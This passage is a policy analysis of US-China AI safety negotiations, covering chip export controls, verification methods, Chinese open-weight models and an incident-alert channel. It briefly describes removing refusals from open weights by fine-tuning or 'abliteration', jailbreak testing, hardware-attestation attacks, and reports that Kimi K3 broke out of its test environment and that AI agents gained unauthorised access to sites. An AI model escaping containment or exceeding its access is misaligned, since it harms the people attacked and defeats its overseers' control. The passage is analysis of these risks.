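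Beijing has already shown how it would react to an American one. In July 2025, after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator may have been looking for a reason to steer buyers towards Huawei. But Pakistani officials had the same suspicion about American locks, and a manufacturer's denial can't settle it.

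The danger is greater if a device can act as well as report. A chip that reports its location could in principle stop working in the wrong place, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. That protects China only if it is one of the parties, and American officials would then have to give Beijing a veto over an American export control.

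Both governments could instead build the device in the open, publish its design and pay outsiders to find flaws. They could also choose at random which units to install and which to take apart. If 5 percent of a batch had been altered, opening 60 units would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered unit. Random checks work against someone tampering with a few devices, provided the examiners can recognise a flaw. They help less against a flaw in the design itself. Baker and colleagues list matching a finished chip to its published design among the problems researchers still have to solve.

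Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could verify how buyers use exported chips, it could replace bans on whole countries with rules about use, and American companies could sell more. The case for the controls rests partly on the US being unable to see inside Chinese data centres. A trusted device for verifying use would weaken that case and make a safety agreement easier to check. It would also weaken the position of any American official who wants the controls in order to keep China behind, so solving the engineering problem would not end the argument over export controls.

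### What has anyone tested?

In a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check large-scale AI work, meaning work that uses thousands of chips for months. Three rely on technology and three rely on people. The researchers think each could eventually be sufficient alone, so checking could still work if some of the methods failed.

| Method | How it works | How far along it was |
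| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | Some features are on sale, but existing chips may be too insecure |
| Network taps | A device reads the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Might fit existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors repeat part of the declared work and check that the power used adds up | Meters exist, but the analysis is unsolved |
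| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Intelligence | Each country spies on the other | In use, and harder for outsiders to confirm |

As of July 2025, many of the technical tools had not been built or stress-tested, and Baker and colleagues expected a determined cheat to get around them until researchers made substantial progress.

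Some checks have been partly tested. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates where its chips are and had demonstrated it privately, but a company checking cooperative customers isn't facing a government that wants to deceive it. In 2023, Dami Choi and colleagues tested ways to confirm which data had trained a model, using language models that are tiny by today's standards.

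The security features already on sale have fared worst under attack. In October 2025 university researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. With those keys they could also fake the reports used to verify how Nvidia's chips are running. The attack requires physical access to the machine. Cloud customers can hope that the data centre's owner won't attack the hardware, but under a treaty the owner is the party most likely to cheat.

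The methods that depend on people leak little technology and need no new equipment. They work better when more people know the secret. If each of 500 people involved in a hidden training run had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would is about 92 percent. With 50 people, it falls to about 22 percent. These figures are invented and assume that each person decides independently. Fear of the police would undermine that assumption, especially in China. These methods also become weaker as AI agents take over more of the work of building models, because fewer people need to know.

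Rivals have tested checking equipment together before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured a nuclear explosion at each to compare ways of estimating its size. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping arms control. An AI version could be much cheaper. Engineers from both countries could put a network tap on a few hundred old chips training a model whose weights are already public, then spend a month trying to fool it. The only secret either side would risk revealing is what it knows about cheating.

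## What do Chinese open-weight models change?

A published AI model is harder to inspect than a data centre, which has an owner who can answer questions, because copies of the model may sit on thousands of computers that nobody has listed. On 14 August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners would have access. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai conceded that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. It published the weights later that month.

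Most leading Chinese developers release their models with open weights. American chip controls affect what these companies can build, but they do not restrict a model after its release.

### Why nobody can take a model back

A company that keeps its model closed runs it on its own computers, so it can look for suspicious use, ban an account, add a filter or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June. A developer that publishes the weights loses these options for good, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing the files later would have no practical effect because copies would still be online.

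Safeguards inside the model can be removed too. A model learns to refuse during training, and that behavior is stored in the same weights as its other abilities. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. A quicker method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and removes it.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gave 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, the model Z.ai had released in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of them, even when the testers used a publicly known jailbreak. It did much better than the DeepSeek model CAISI had tested earlier. But when the testers gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks, without stating a criminal purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive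 biological questions more often than American models did. CAISI didn't test copies with the refusals removed, so a determined user could get at least as much help as these results show. A safety certificate of the kind MacCarthy proposes would describe the version the developer released, but a criminal could use a modified copy.

Open release also matters for loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face faded partly because the agents' runs ended on OpenAI's own computers. If strangers had been running an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could not have ended the runs. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment in tests at AISI, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites.

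Open weights help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French safety group, calls that overstated because hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which change tactics within a week (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Attackers are already using these models. In October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

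### From fewer chips to less danger

The safety case for chip controls depends on Chinese companies training weaker models when they have fewer chips, and on weaker models doing less harm.

Whether weaker models do less harm depends on who can use them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners only, so for most criminals an openly available model six months behind it is more useful. *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research institute Epoch AI's work on the subject, gives an example from October. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before the repaired browser reaches users, and anyone who reads a fix can work out what the flaw was. GLM-5.3, though not the best model in the world, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

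The controls also restrict the wrong users for this purpose. They limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent, but someone in the Philippines or France can download a Chinese model and legally run it on the best Nvidia hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented Nvidia chips, including the H200. A single attacker also doesn't need many chips. At the companies' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far in the attack. At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 217 attempts with GLM-5.2.

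If the Chinese military or intelligence services want to run thousands of agents day and night inside China, they need chips there. Chip controls are therefore better suited to limiting China's large-scale use of AI than to preventing everyone else from misusing Chinese models.

### How far behind are the open models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI used it to estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model wasn't clearly better. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of repeated resamplings of the benchmark scores. This is a lenient test, and the lag grew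 to six months when Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher.

AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 separate tasks, ranging from technical novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the separate tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks have no defenders.

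| Who measured it | What they compared | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
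| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

In 2025 AISI measured a gap in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch's October figure doesn't show that it has widened again, because Epoch uses different tests. But closed models made one of their largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Epoch counts from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of January or February, before that jump. Nobody yet knows how long an open model will take to match the April models.

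Most of these figures probably make open models look closer than they are. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. CAISI found an example in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai claimed came close to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at coding. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent to Opus 4.8's 87 on a public coding benchmark, but 42 to 61 on a private one that CAISI wrote. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month gap nearly eight months. The leading closed companies also keep some models to themselves, and no index can include those. However, AISI didn't spend time getting the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

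### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. Epoch's table includes estimates of the compute used to train some models:

| Model | Released | Training compute, in operations | Capabilities index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (xAI, American) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, American) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
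| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, Chinese) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 about six months later with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. Epoch calls both American estimates speculative, and the three scores are too close for it to rank the models confidently. Even if the Grok figure were ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 would have used only about one-ninth of the compute. At the rate used earlier to interpret the November chip rule, about 2,200 H100 chips could perform the computation for Kimi K2.5 in 90 days. That is about three times the export threshold, so Washington could restrict the cluster, but a safety rule set at 10^26 operations would not cover the model.

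Some of the saving comes from following other companies, because a follower knows which ideas worked and doesn't pay for the failures. Distillation, the practice behind Anthropic's accusations, also saves money. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 of being distilled from two American models. They haven't proved it, and Z.ai didn't respond. Open release adds to the saving, since each Chinese company can study and build on what the others publish.

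A third source is work done after the main training run. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that it started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. It also reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected and more than doubled on tests of exploiting flaws. If the developer's claims about its own product are right, a company can make a model much more dangerous without starting a new giant training run that a treaty could count.

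Chips matter more when many people want to use a model, because even a distilled or stolen model needs computing power to serve customers on a large scale. ChinaTalk notes that the November threshold is low enough to catch big clusters built for this. The chip shortage is affecting users. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, to keep chips for training, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Moonshot apologised in October for limiting use of its updated Kimi model.

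A chip shortage can hurt Chinese companies' AI services before it stops them from developing new models. It may also encourage companies to publish weights, because a company that can't serve foreign customers from its own data centres can still win them by letting them run the model in their own.

DeepSeek's attempt to train its V5 model on Huawei chips could further weaken American chip controls. If it works, limits on Nvidia chips would no longer determine whether a Chinese company can train a frontier model, though they would still affect how many it can train. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chip this year, well short of demand, and American controls on chipmaking equipment are a large part of the reason. Those equipment controls would then slow Chinese open models more than the chip controls would. Most of Washington's influence over when a model is released would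 also pass to Beijing.

### Who decides what Chinese companies publish?

Until recently Beijing showed little sign of wanting to limit the release of Chinese models. It supported open models, which spread Chinese technology without an export licence. Singapore's flagship language model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese model that received government money is built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Any limit on Chinese releases would therefore also affect American allies.

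On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding AI models to the country's list of controlled technology exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three tests, any of which would bring a model's weights and the know-how behind it under licensing:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, or weights.
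- It ranks among the world's top 10 on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

The compute threshold is the same one American regulators have used. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached it, and only four had more than two trillion parameters. The ranking test is vague enough to cover many more models. A month later the US formally removed its own control on the weights of closed models, so for now Beijing is the government proposing to license model weights.

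The Chinese ministry justified its proposed export controls partly on safety grounds. It cited the risk that criminals or hostile groups would use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and said it wanted AI to remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But the draft is most lenient on open releases, which can't be reversed. Open-source technology that is already public is exempt, and new open-source exports would get automatic licences. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says it is unclear what the promised "immediate clearance" would mean in practice. If officials approve every filing without review, the rule will give Beijing a record of releases but won't stop dangerous ones.

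ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property, which would explain why they restrict selling a company more than publishing its model. State media give this reading some support: Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who want to prevent the outflow of core technologies. ChinaTalk also points out that exempting public technology gives developers a reason to rush out new models before the rule takes effect. That incentive is bad for safety. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so.

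Chinese companies have begun to limit what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking skills before release. Reducing a skill lasts longer than training a model to refuse, because users can't unlock a skill the model lacks, though someone with enough chips and data could teach it again. Safety motives are hard to separate from commercial ones, since Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

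The United States has supported open models but may restrict them. A government report of July 2024 recommended no restrictions, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the Trump administration praised open models' "geostrategic value" and promised to support them. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly don't cover open ones. Yet by August 2026 the administration seemed to be considering regulation, and Washington was debating whether to ban Chinese models.

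Beijing has good reason to connect that debate with the chip controls. Open release helps Chinese developers compete with fewer chips, so an American request to stop on safety grounds would undermine the strategy that the controls pushed them towards. When American officials threatened sanctions over distillation in July, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused them of "stigmatizing" Chinese companies. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep requests to stop open release out of the talks. They suggest that the two countries instead work together on making safeguards survive in models that users can modify, which nobody in either country knows how to do.

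### Leave the controls aside, or hold on to them?

Some people could conclude that chip controls matter less for safety than their supporters claim, so negotiators can ignore them. Dangerous capabilities reach the public through open models a few months after they appear in closed ones, whatever Washington does about chips. The useful subjects for talks are then how developers test models before releasing them and how quickly everyone patches their software, neither of which requires a decision on chip export licences.

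Others could conclude the opposite. Nobody can recall a model once it is released, so what happens before release matters most, and a chip shortage is one of the few things outside Beijing's control that can delay a release. AISI describes the lag between the best closed models and open ones as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before criminals get similar abilities without safeguards.

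The value of a delay depends on how long the repairs take. Suppose an open model arrives five months after a closed one with the same hacking skill, and chip controls stretch this gap to seven months. The two extra months are an invented figure, deliberately lower than the six months of compute that ChinaTalk expects China to lose under the November rule, because capability is probably delayed by less.

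| Time defenders need | Months exposed with a 5-month lag | Months exposed with a 7-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 0 | 0 |
| 7 months | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months | 7 | 5 |
| 24 months | 19 | 17 |

The delay removes the danger only for defenders who were already nearly ready, as a browser maker might be. A hospital with ten-year-old equipment would gain two of the nineteen months it needs.

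A longer lag has a real benefit, but mostly for one side. Anthropic's repair programme for Mythos left out China, so Chinese hospitals would get no head start from the delay. They would only wait longer for open models that could help them find flaws in their own systems. Beijing is therefore unlikely to see a longer lag as a safety measure.

Keeping China behind might also make Beijing less careful about release. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which Beijing gives companies room to grow when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. The October draft fits this pattern, since it followed a summer in which Chinese companies closed in on their American rivals. But it also followed that summer's hacking incidents, which could have prompted it on their own, and the control Singer and Sheehan describe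 is largely ideological. If they are right, though, tighter chip controls would delay Chinese models but make Beijing less interested in adding a delay of its own.

I think the case for delay is a good reason for Washington to keep some controls but a weak reason to bring them into the talks. Officials who believe the controls protect defenders won't trade them away, and those who believe the controls do little for safety have no need to discuss them, so both would leave chips off the agenda. The talks would still involve the rivalry, because the release of open models is contested too. OpenAI and Google also publish weights for some of their models, and Beijing would find it much easier to take an American proposal to test or delay open models seriously if it covered those too.

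## Which AI risks could be handled apart from the rivalry?

A rule on open models would change how Chinese companies compete. A warning that an AI agent has escaped would change that much less. Four tests can sort such measures by how easily Washington and Beijing could keep them out of the contest over chips and models:

- Does the measure limit chips, models or know-how that one side denies the other?
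- Does it require either side to reveal them?
- Would each side want it even if the other did nothing?
- Would a side that cheated gain an advantage?

A measure is easiest to separate when the answers are no, no, yes and no.

The last two questions can have different answers. In both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, a government won't act alone, but only in the prisoner's dilemma would it cheat if its rival acted too. A government might also be willing to act alone but prefer to leave the work to the other side, like someone who would clear snow from a shared driveway but hopes the neighbour will do it.

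The answers below are judgements, and the wording of an actual agreement could change several of them.

| Measure | Limits contested items? | Reveals them? | Wanted even alone? | Does cheating pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of nuclear use | No, only who gives the order | No | Yes, leaders want to keep the decision | Hardly, since secret automation deters nobody |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Not chips or models, but how armies use them | Checking it would | Partly, since commanders want both control and speed | Yes, the faster army may win |
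| Incident notification | No | Some details of the failure | Yes, if an accident could look like an attack | A little, by hiding embarrassing failures |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | Yes, if it restricts publishing weights | Little | Mostly, though each counts only harm to itself | A little, for companies that skip customer checks |
| Shared tests for biological risk | No | Dangerous biology, but little about building models | Yes | Hardly |
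| Shared tests for cyber risk | No | Yes, hacking skills | Testing yes, sharing no | Yes, by taking methods and giving none back |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | No | Yes, though it works better if both do it | Hardly, beyond a few extra sales |
| Protecting weights from theft | No | Only if the sides share their methods | Yes | No, carelessness hurts the careless side first |
| Limits on training or automated AI research | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, possibly a great deal |

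### Keeping people in command

When nuclear weapons and AI come up together, most people think first of a machine starting a nuclear war, according to Ford (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. The 2024 promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands passes all four tests. Washington committed itself to human control in its 2022 nuclear policy review, before Beijing promised anything. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want a system that fires back without them, but it would have little reason to build one secretly, because such a system deters only an enemy who knows about it.

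The promise covers the launch order but not the advice that precedes it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could cause a nuclear war by reinforcing leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming them with information during a crisis. A president who misjudged an attack after reading a faulty AI summary, and then ordered a launch himself, would not have broken the promise.

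Something like this may already have happened with conventional forces. Biddle (2026) drew attention to the case in September in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. According to Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese ship and wrongly concluded that it was carrying nuclear materials. US aircraft were reportedly in the air to intercept the ship before anyone caught the mistake. The account is second-hand, but if it is right, the human analyst didn't prevent the error.

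The Shenzhen understanding on major military operations does worse on the tests. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. Even the stricter rule might achieve little, since an officer confirming 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries. An army that secretly removed the human from the decision would gain speed, and outsiders would struggle to notice. So this promise is easy to separate from the chip dispute but hard to separate from the military rivalry.

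The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* mentions two narrower proposals, putting nuclear systems off limits and requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks. Both countries would be safer if no AI agent touched the computers that control nuclear weapons. But each would also like to know what is on the other's computers, so both would be tempted to break a ban on intrusion.

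### Biology, hacking and stolen weights

Proposals for talks usually group biological and cyber tests together, but it would probably be better to separate them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, because neither government wants such weapons to spread to third parties. The US nuclear weapons agency's method might be adapted for this. Since April 2024 the agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. It also worked with the company on filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are now learning how those filters were designed without the secret information leaving the laboratory.

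Chinese testing has had a different purpose from American testing, which measures whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than a search engine does. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a state-linked Chinese institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as a kind of illegal content, in the same broad category as gambling and pornography, so its test showed whether a model would say forbidden things. A Chinese draft safety standard of 2024 mentioned using AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. China's revised AI safety framework of September 2025 explicitly covers these dangers and loss of control, so an exchange on biology would now have more to build on.

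Cyber tests are much harder to share. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a secret benchmark to decide when a model's hacking skills call for government review. Asia Society attributes the secrecy to fear that a published threshold would reveal something about American cyber operations. Since the government keeps the test from the American public, it is unlikely to share it with Beijing.

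The two governments would also disagree about who counts as a non-state actor. The category is fairly clear in biology but not in hacking, where American prosecutors have charged employees of Chinese companies with breaking into computers for the Chinese state.

Screening DNA orders avoids most of these problems. Companies make DNA to customers' designs, and those that screen orders compare each design with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is before shipping. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook, so nobody has to inspect a model. Each country gains by screening at home, but a customer refused in one country can try another, so each gains more if both do it. Singer makes a similar point about physical security at biological laboratories, which would have to improve worldwide but needs the United States and China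 to lay the foundation. This area isn't fully separate from the rivalry, though, since the technologies China proposed to control in October include some in biomedicine.

Guarding model weights against theft passes the third test easily, because a company wants to keep its own property. But the best security also keeps out the other country's spies. Washington has little reason to help a Chinese laboratory build defenses that the National Security Agency might want to breach, and Beijing has little reason to help American laboratories for the same reason. Each side can protect its own weights without an agreement. The two governments could agree in general terms that everyone should do so, but they are much less likely to give each other detailed help.

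### Limits on training

A limit on training fails all four tests. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless called for putting a slowdown of frontier AI on the agenda in September, to help the two countries keep human control over AI while they compete. The best reply is R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which supports talks but warns that limits on American companies would let other nations catch up or move ahead.

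Limits on automated AI research would be even harder to separate from the rivalry. Inspectors might find a giant training run because it needs a huge cluster for months. But a company that uses AI agents to improve its training methods may do so on chips it already has, and this may look like ordinary engineering. To enforce a limit, an inspector would have to follow the daily work of the company's staff and agents, which would reveal much of its know-how.

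### What would count as an AI incident?

Incident notification is the only measure on the list that Washington and Beijing have agreed to build, so its design matters most. Neither government's September text defines "incident". Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

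Experts who spoke to VOA differ on how serious an AI incident must be to prompt a call between the two governments. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent got into a Chinese government site but did no damage, as when OpenAI's model entered a Medicare statistics service in Australia, Triolo's standard would require a call, but Chan's probably wouldn't.

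A low bar for alerting the other country would produce many warnings, some trivial, while a high bar might delay the call until a hospital had already lost its computers. The two countries could combine these approaches by sending routine written notices of intrusions and calling immediately about anything that threatens lives or military systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that both countries' leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

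She also distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government won't use the channel to report its own attack, so the channel is mainly useful for accidents and for attacks by third parties. Whoever answers has to work out whether the caller is telling the truth.

Suppose Chinese officials discover American AI agents in a power company's computer systems and think there is a 30 percent chance that the attack is deliberate. Washington calls to say it was an accident, and it would make that call in 80 percent of real accidents. These figures are invented.

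| How often an attacker would also call and claim an accident | Chance that the attack is deliberate, after the call |
| --- | --- |
| 20 percent | about 10 percent |
| 80 percent | still 30 percent |

If the caller is as likely to be lying as telling the truth, the call changes nothing. It becomes convincing when the caller shares something a real attacker wouldn't give up, such as the internet addresses and stolen passwords the agents are using. The power company can use those to remove the agents from its systems.

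### What an alert gives away

The details that make an alert believable may also be sensitive:

| Detail | What the recipient can do with it | What the sender gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time, and computers affected | Look for the intrusion | Almost nothing, since the recipient's own records may show it |
| Addresses and passwords in use | Shut the agents out | A little about the developer's network |
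| The software flaw that let the agents in | Repair it | A way into every computer that still has the flaw |
| The agents' instructions and written reasoning | Judge whether it was an accident | Something about how the developer trains and tests its models |

The first two would usually be enough to stop an accident. The third is awkward because a newly found flaw is useful to hackers in both governments. The fourth could wait for a later report, with the developer's methods removed.

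None of this requires a government to hand over weights or chips, so a channel can stay mostly separate from the contested technology. But Triolo thinks how long it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. If American officials used a Chinese alert to justify sanctions against the company involved, the alerts would probably stop.

### Who has to report first?

In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange messages about arms control treaties around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers them a useful model but notes that the missiles belonged to governments, so the people sending a notice already knew what had happened. When an AI agent escapes, the company knows first, and some of the breaches of 2026 became public only months later or only because the company reported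 itself. She thinks a similar channel for AI would be pointless without state regulation that holds the companies to account.

"Pointless" is a little strong, because a government that did learn of an accident could still use the line. But she is right about the order, and Triolo also thinks both countries first need rules that make major companies report serious incidents. American federal policy mostly relies on companies to report voluntarily. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face was over in about two days, so a report on the 15-day timetable would have helped others learn from it but come far too late to warn them.

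China's existing rules on incident reporting put Beijing ahead of Washington on paper, and the US government might be slow to find out about an incident at an American company. But a Chinese company may have reasons to say as little as possible to a regulator that also polices political speech, and the regulator may not want to tell Washington about an embarrassing failure, so China might be slow to share what it knows.

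### Who answers the phone?

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't identify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Asia Society calls the underlying difficulty an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that few people both understand frontier models and have the authority to give orders.

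In the United States, Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the dialogue with a small staff. CAISI has the most expertise in testing models but does not regulate anyone, and in April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days. The National Security Agency has skill and influence, but as a spy agency it is poorly suited to reassuring Beijing.

China's foreign ministry can talk to Americans but lacks technical capacity and can't direct the powerful agencies. The internet regulator has authority over AI services. The country's AI safety association, launched in 2025, is a network of institutes and doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do.

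CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency team, may be the most natural pair to exchange technical alerts. Both already handle intrusions, and neither negotiates tariffs. Each would also need someone on call with access to the top leadership, since a technician can't promise that no attack is under way.

Asia Society argues that the 2024 Geneva talks did not outlast the Biden administration because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran them without support from technical institutions. That may explain why nothing carried over to the next administration in January 2025. It is a less convincing explanation for why the same officials, still in their jobs, didn't meet again in the eight months before that.

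### How earlier lines performed

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph courier to send urgent messages home. According to Lawfare, the ambassador later said his staff could only pray that the courier wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. A hotline set up in 1963 replaced the courier, and leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

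The American record with China is worse. The two countries set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin didn't speak to President Clinton for a week. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001, US diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

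Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argued for a new hotline in June 2024. Three weeks later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published his article on why the existing crisis line with China doesn't work. One can support a hotline and still doubt that Beijing will answer it, but the design should account for those doubts. Chinese officials below the top may be unable to speak before the leadership has decided what to say. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show displeasure. Some Chinese analysts suspect that crisis lines encourage American ships and planes to take more risks near China.

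A channel that carries routine messages is less exposed to all three problems. If technicians exchange a notice every week, sending another one during a crisis doesn't require a political decision, and stopping would be easy to notice. The nuclear centres work roughly this way. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum for AI that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed encounters at sea since 1998. They conclude that such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

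That agreement lasted, but China cancelled its meetings over Taiwan in 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024. Regular meetings had made the forum easier to revive, but they didn't keep it open in a crisis. An AI channel would probably work best as an automatic exchange of technical notices that continues when officials stop meeting.

### Choosing topics by what governments have written

Siddiqui and colleagues chose subjects for talks by looking for what the two countries' documents already had in common, rather than by asking what each government would gain by cheating. In spring 2024 they took 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from two existing collections and from company papers, leaving out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own public. They sorted 430 passages from these documents using a classification of AI risks and rules from Georgetown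 University, and recommended only subjects on which they found moderate or strong overlap.

About 85 percent of the American passages come from the federal executive branch, while nearly half of the Chinese ones come from companies. A match between a White House order and a Tencent white paper is weaker evidence of common ground between the governments than a match between two government texts.

The paper makes four recommendations:

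- The governments should discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and keep those capabilities from non-state actors, including by preventing the theft of weights.
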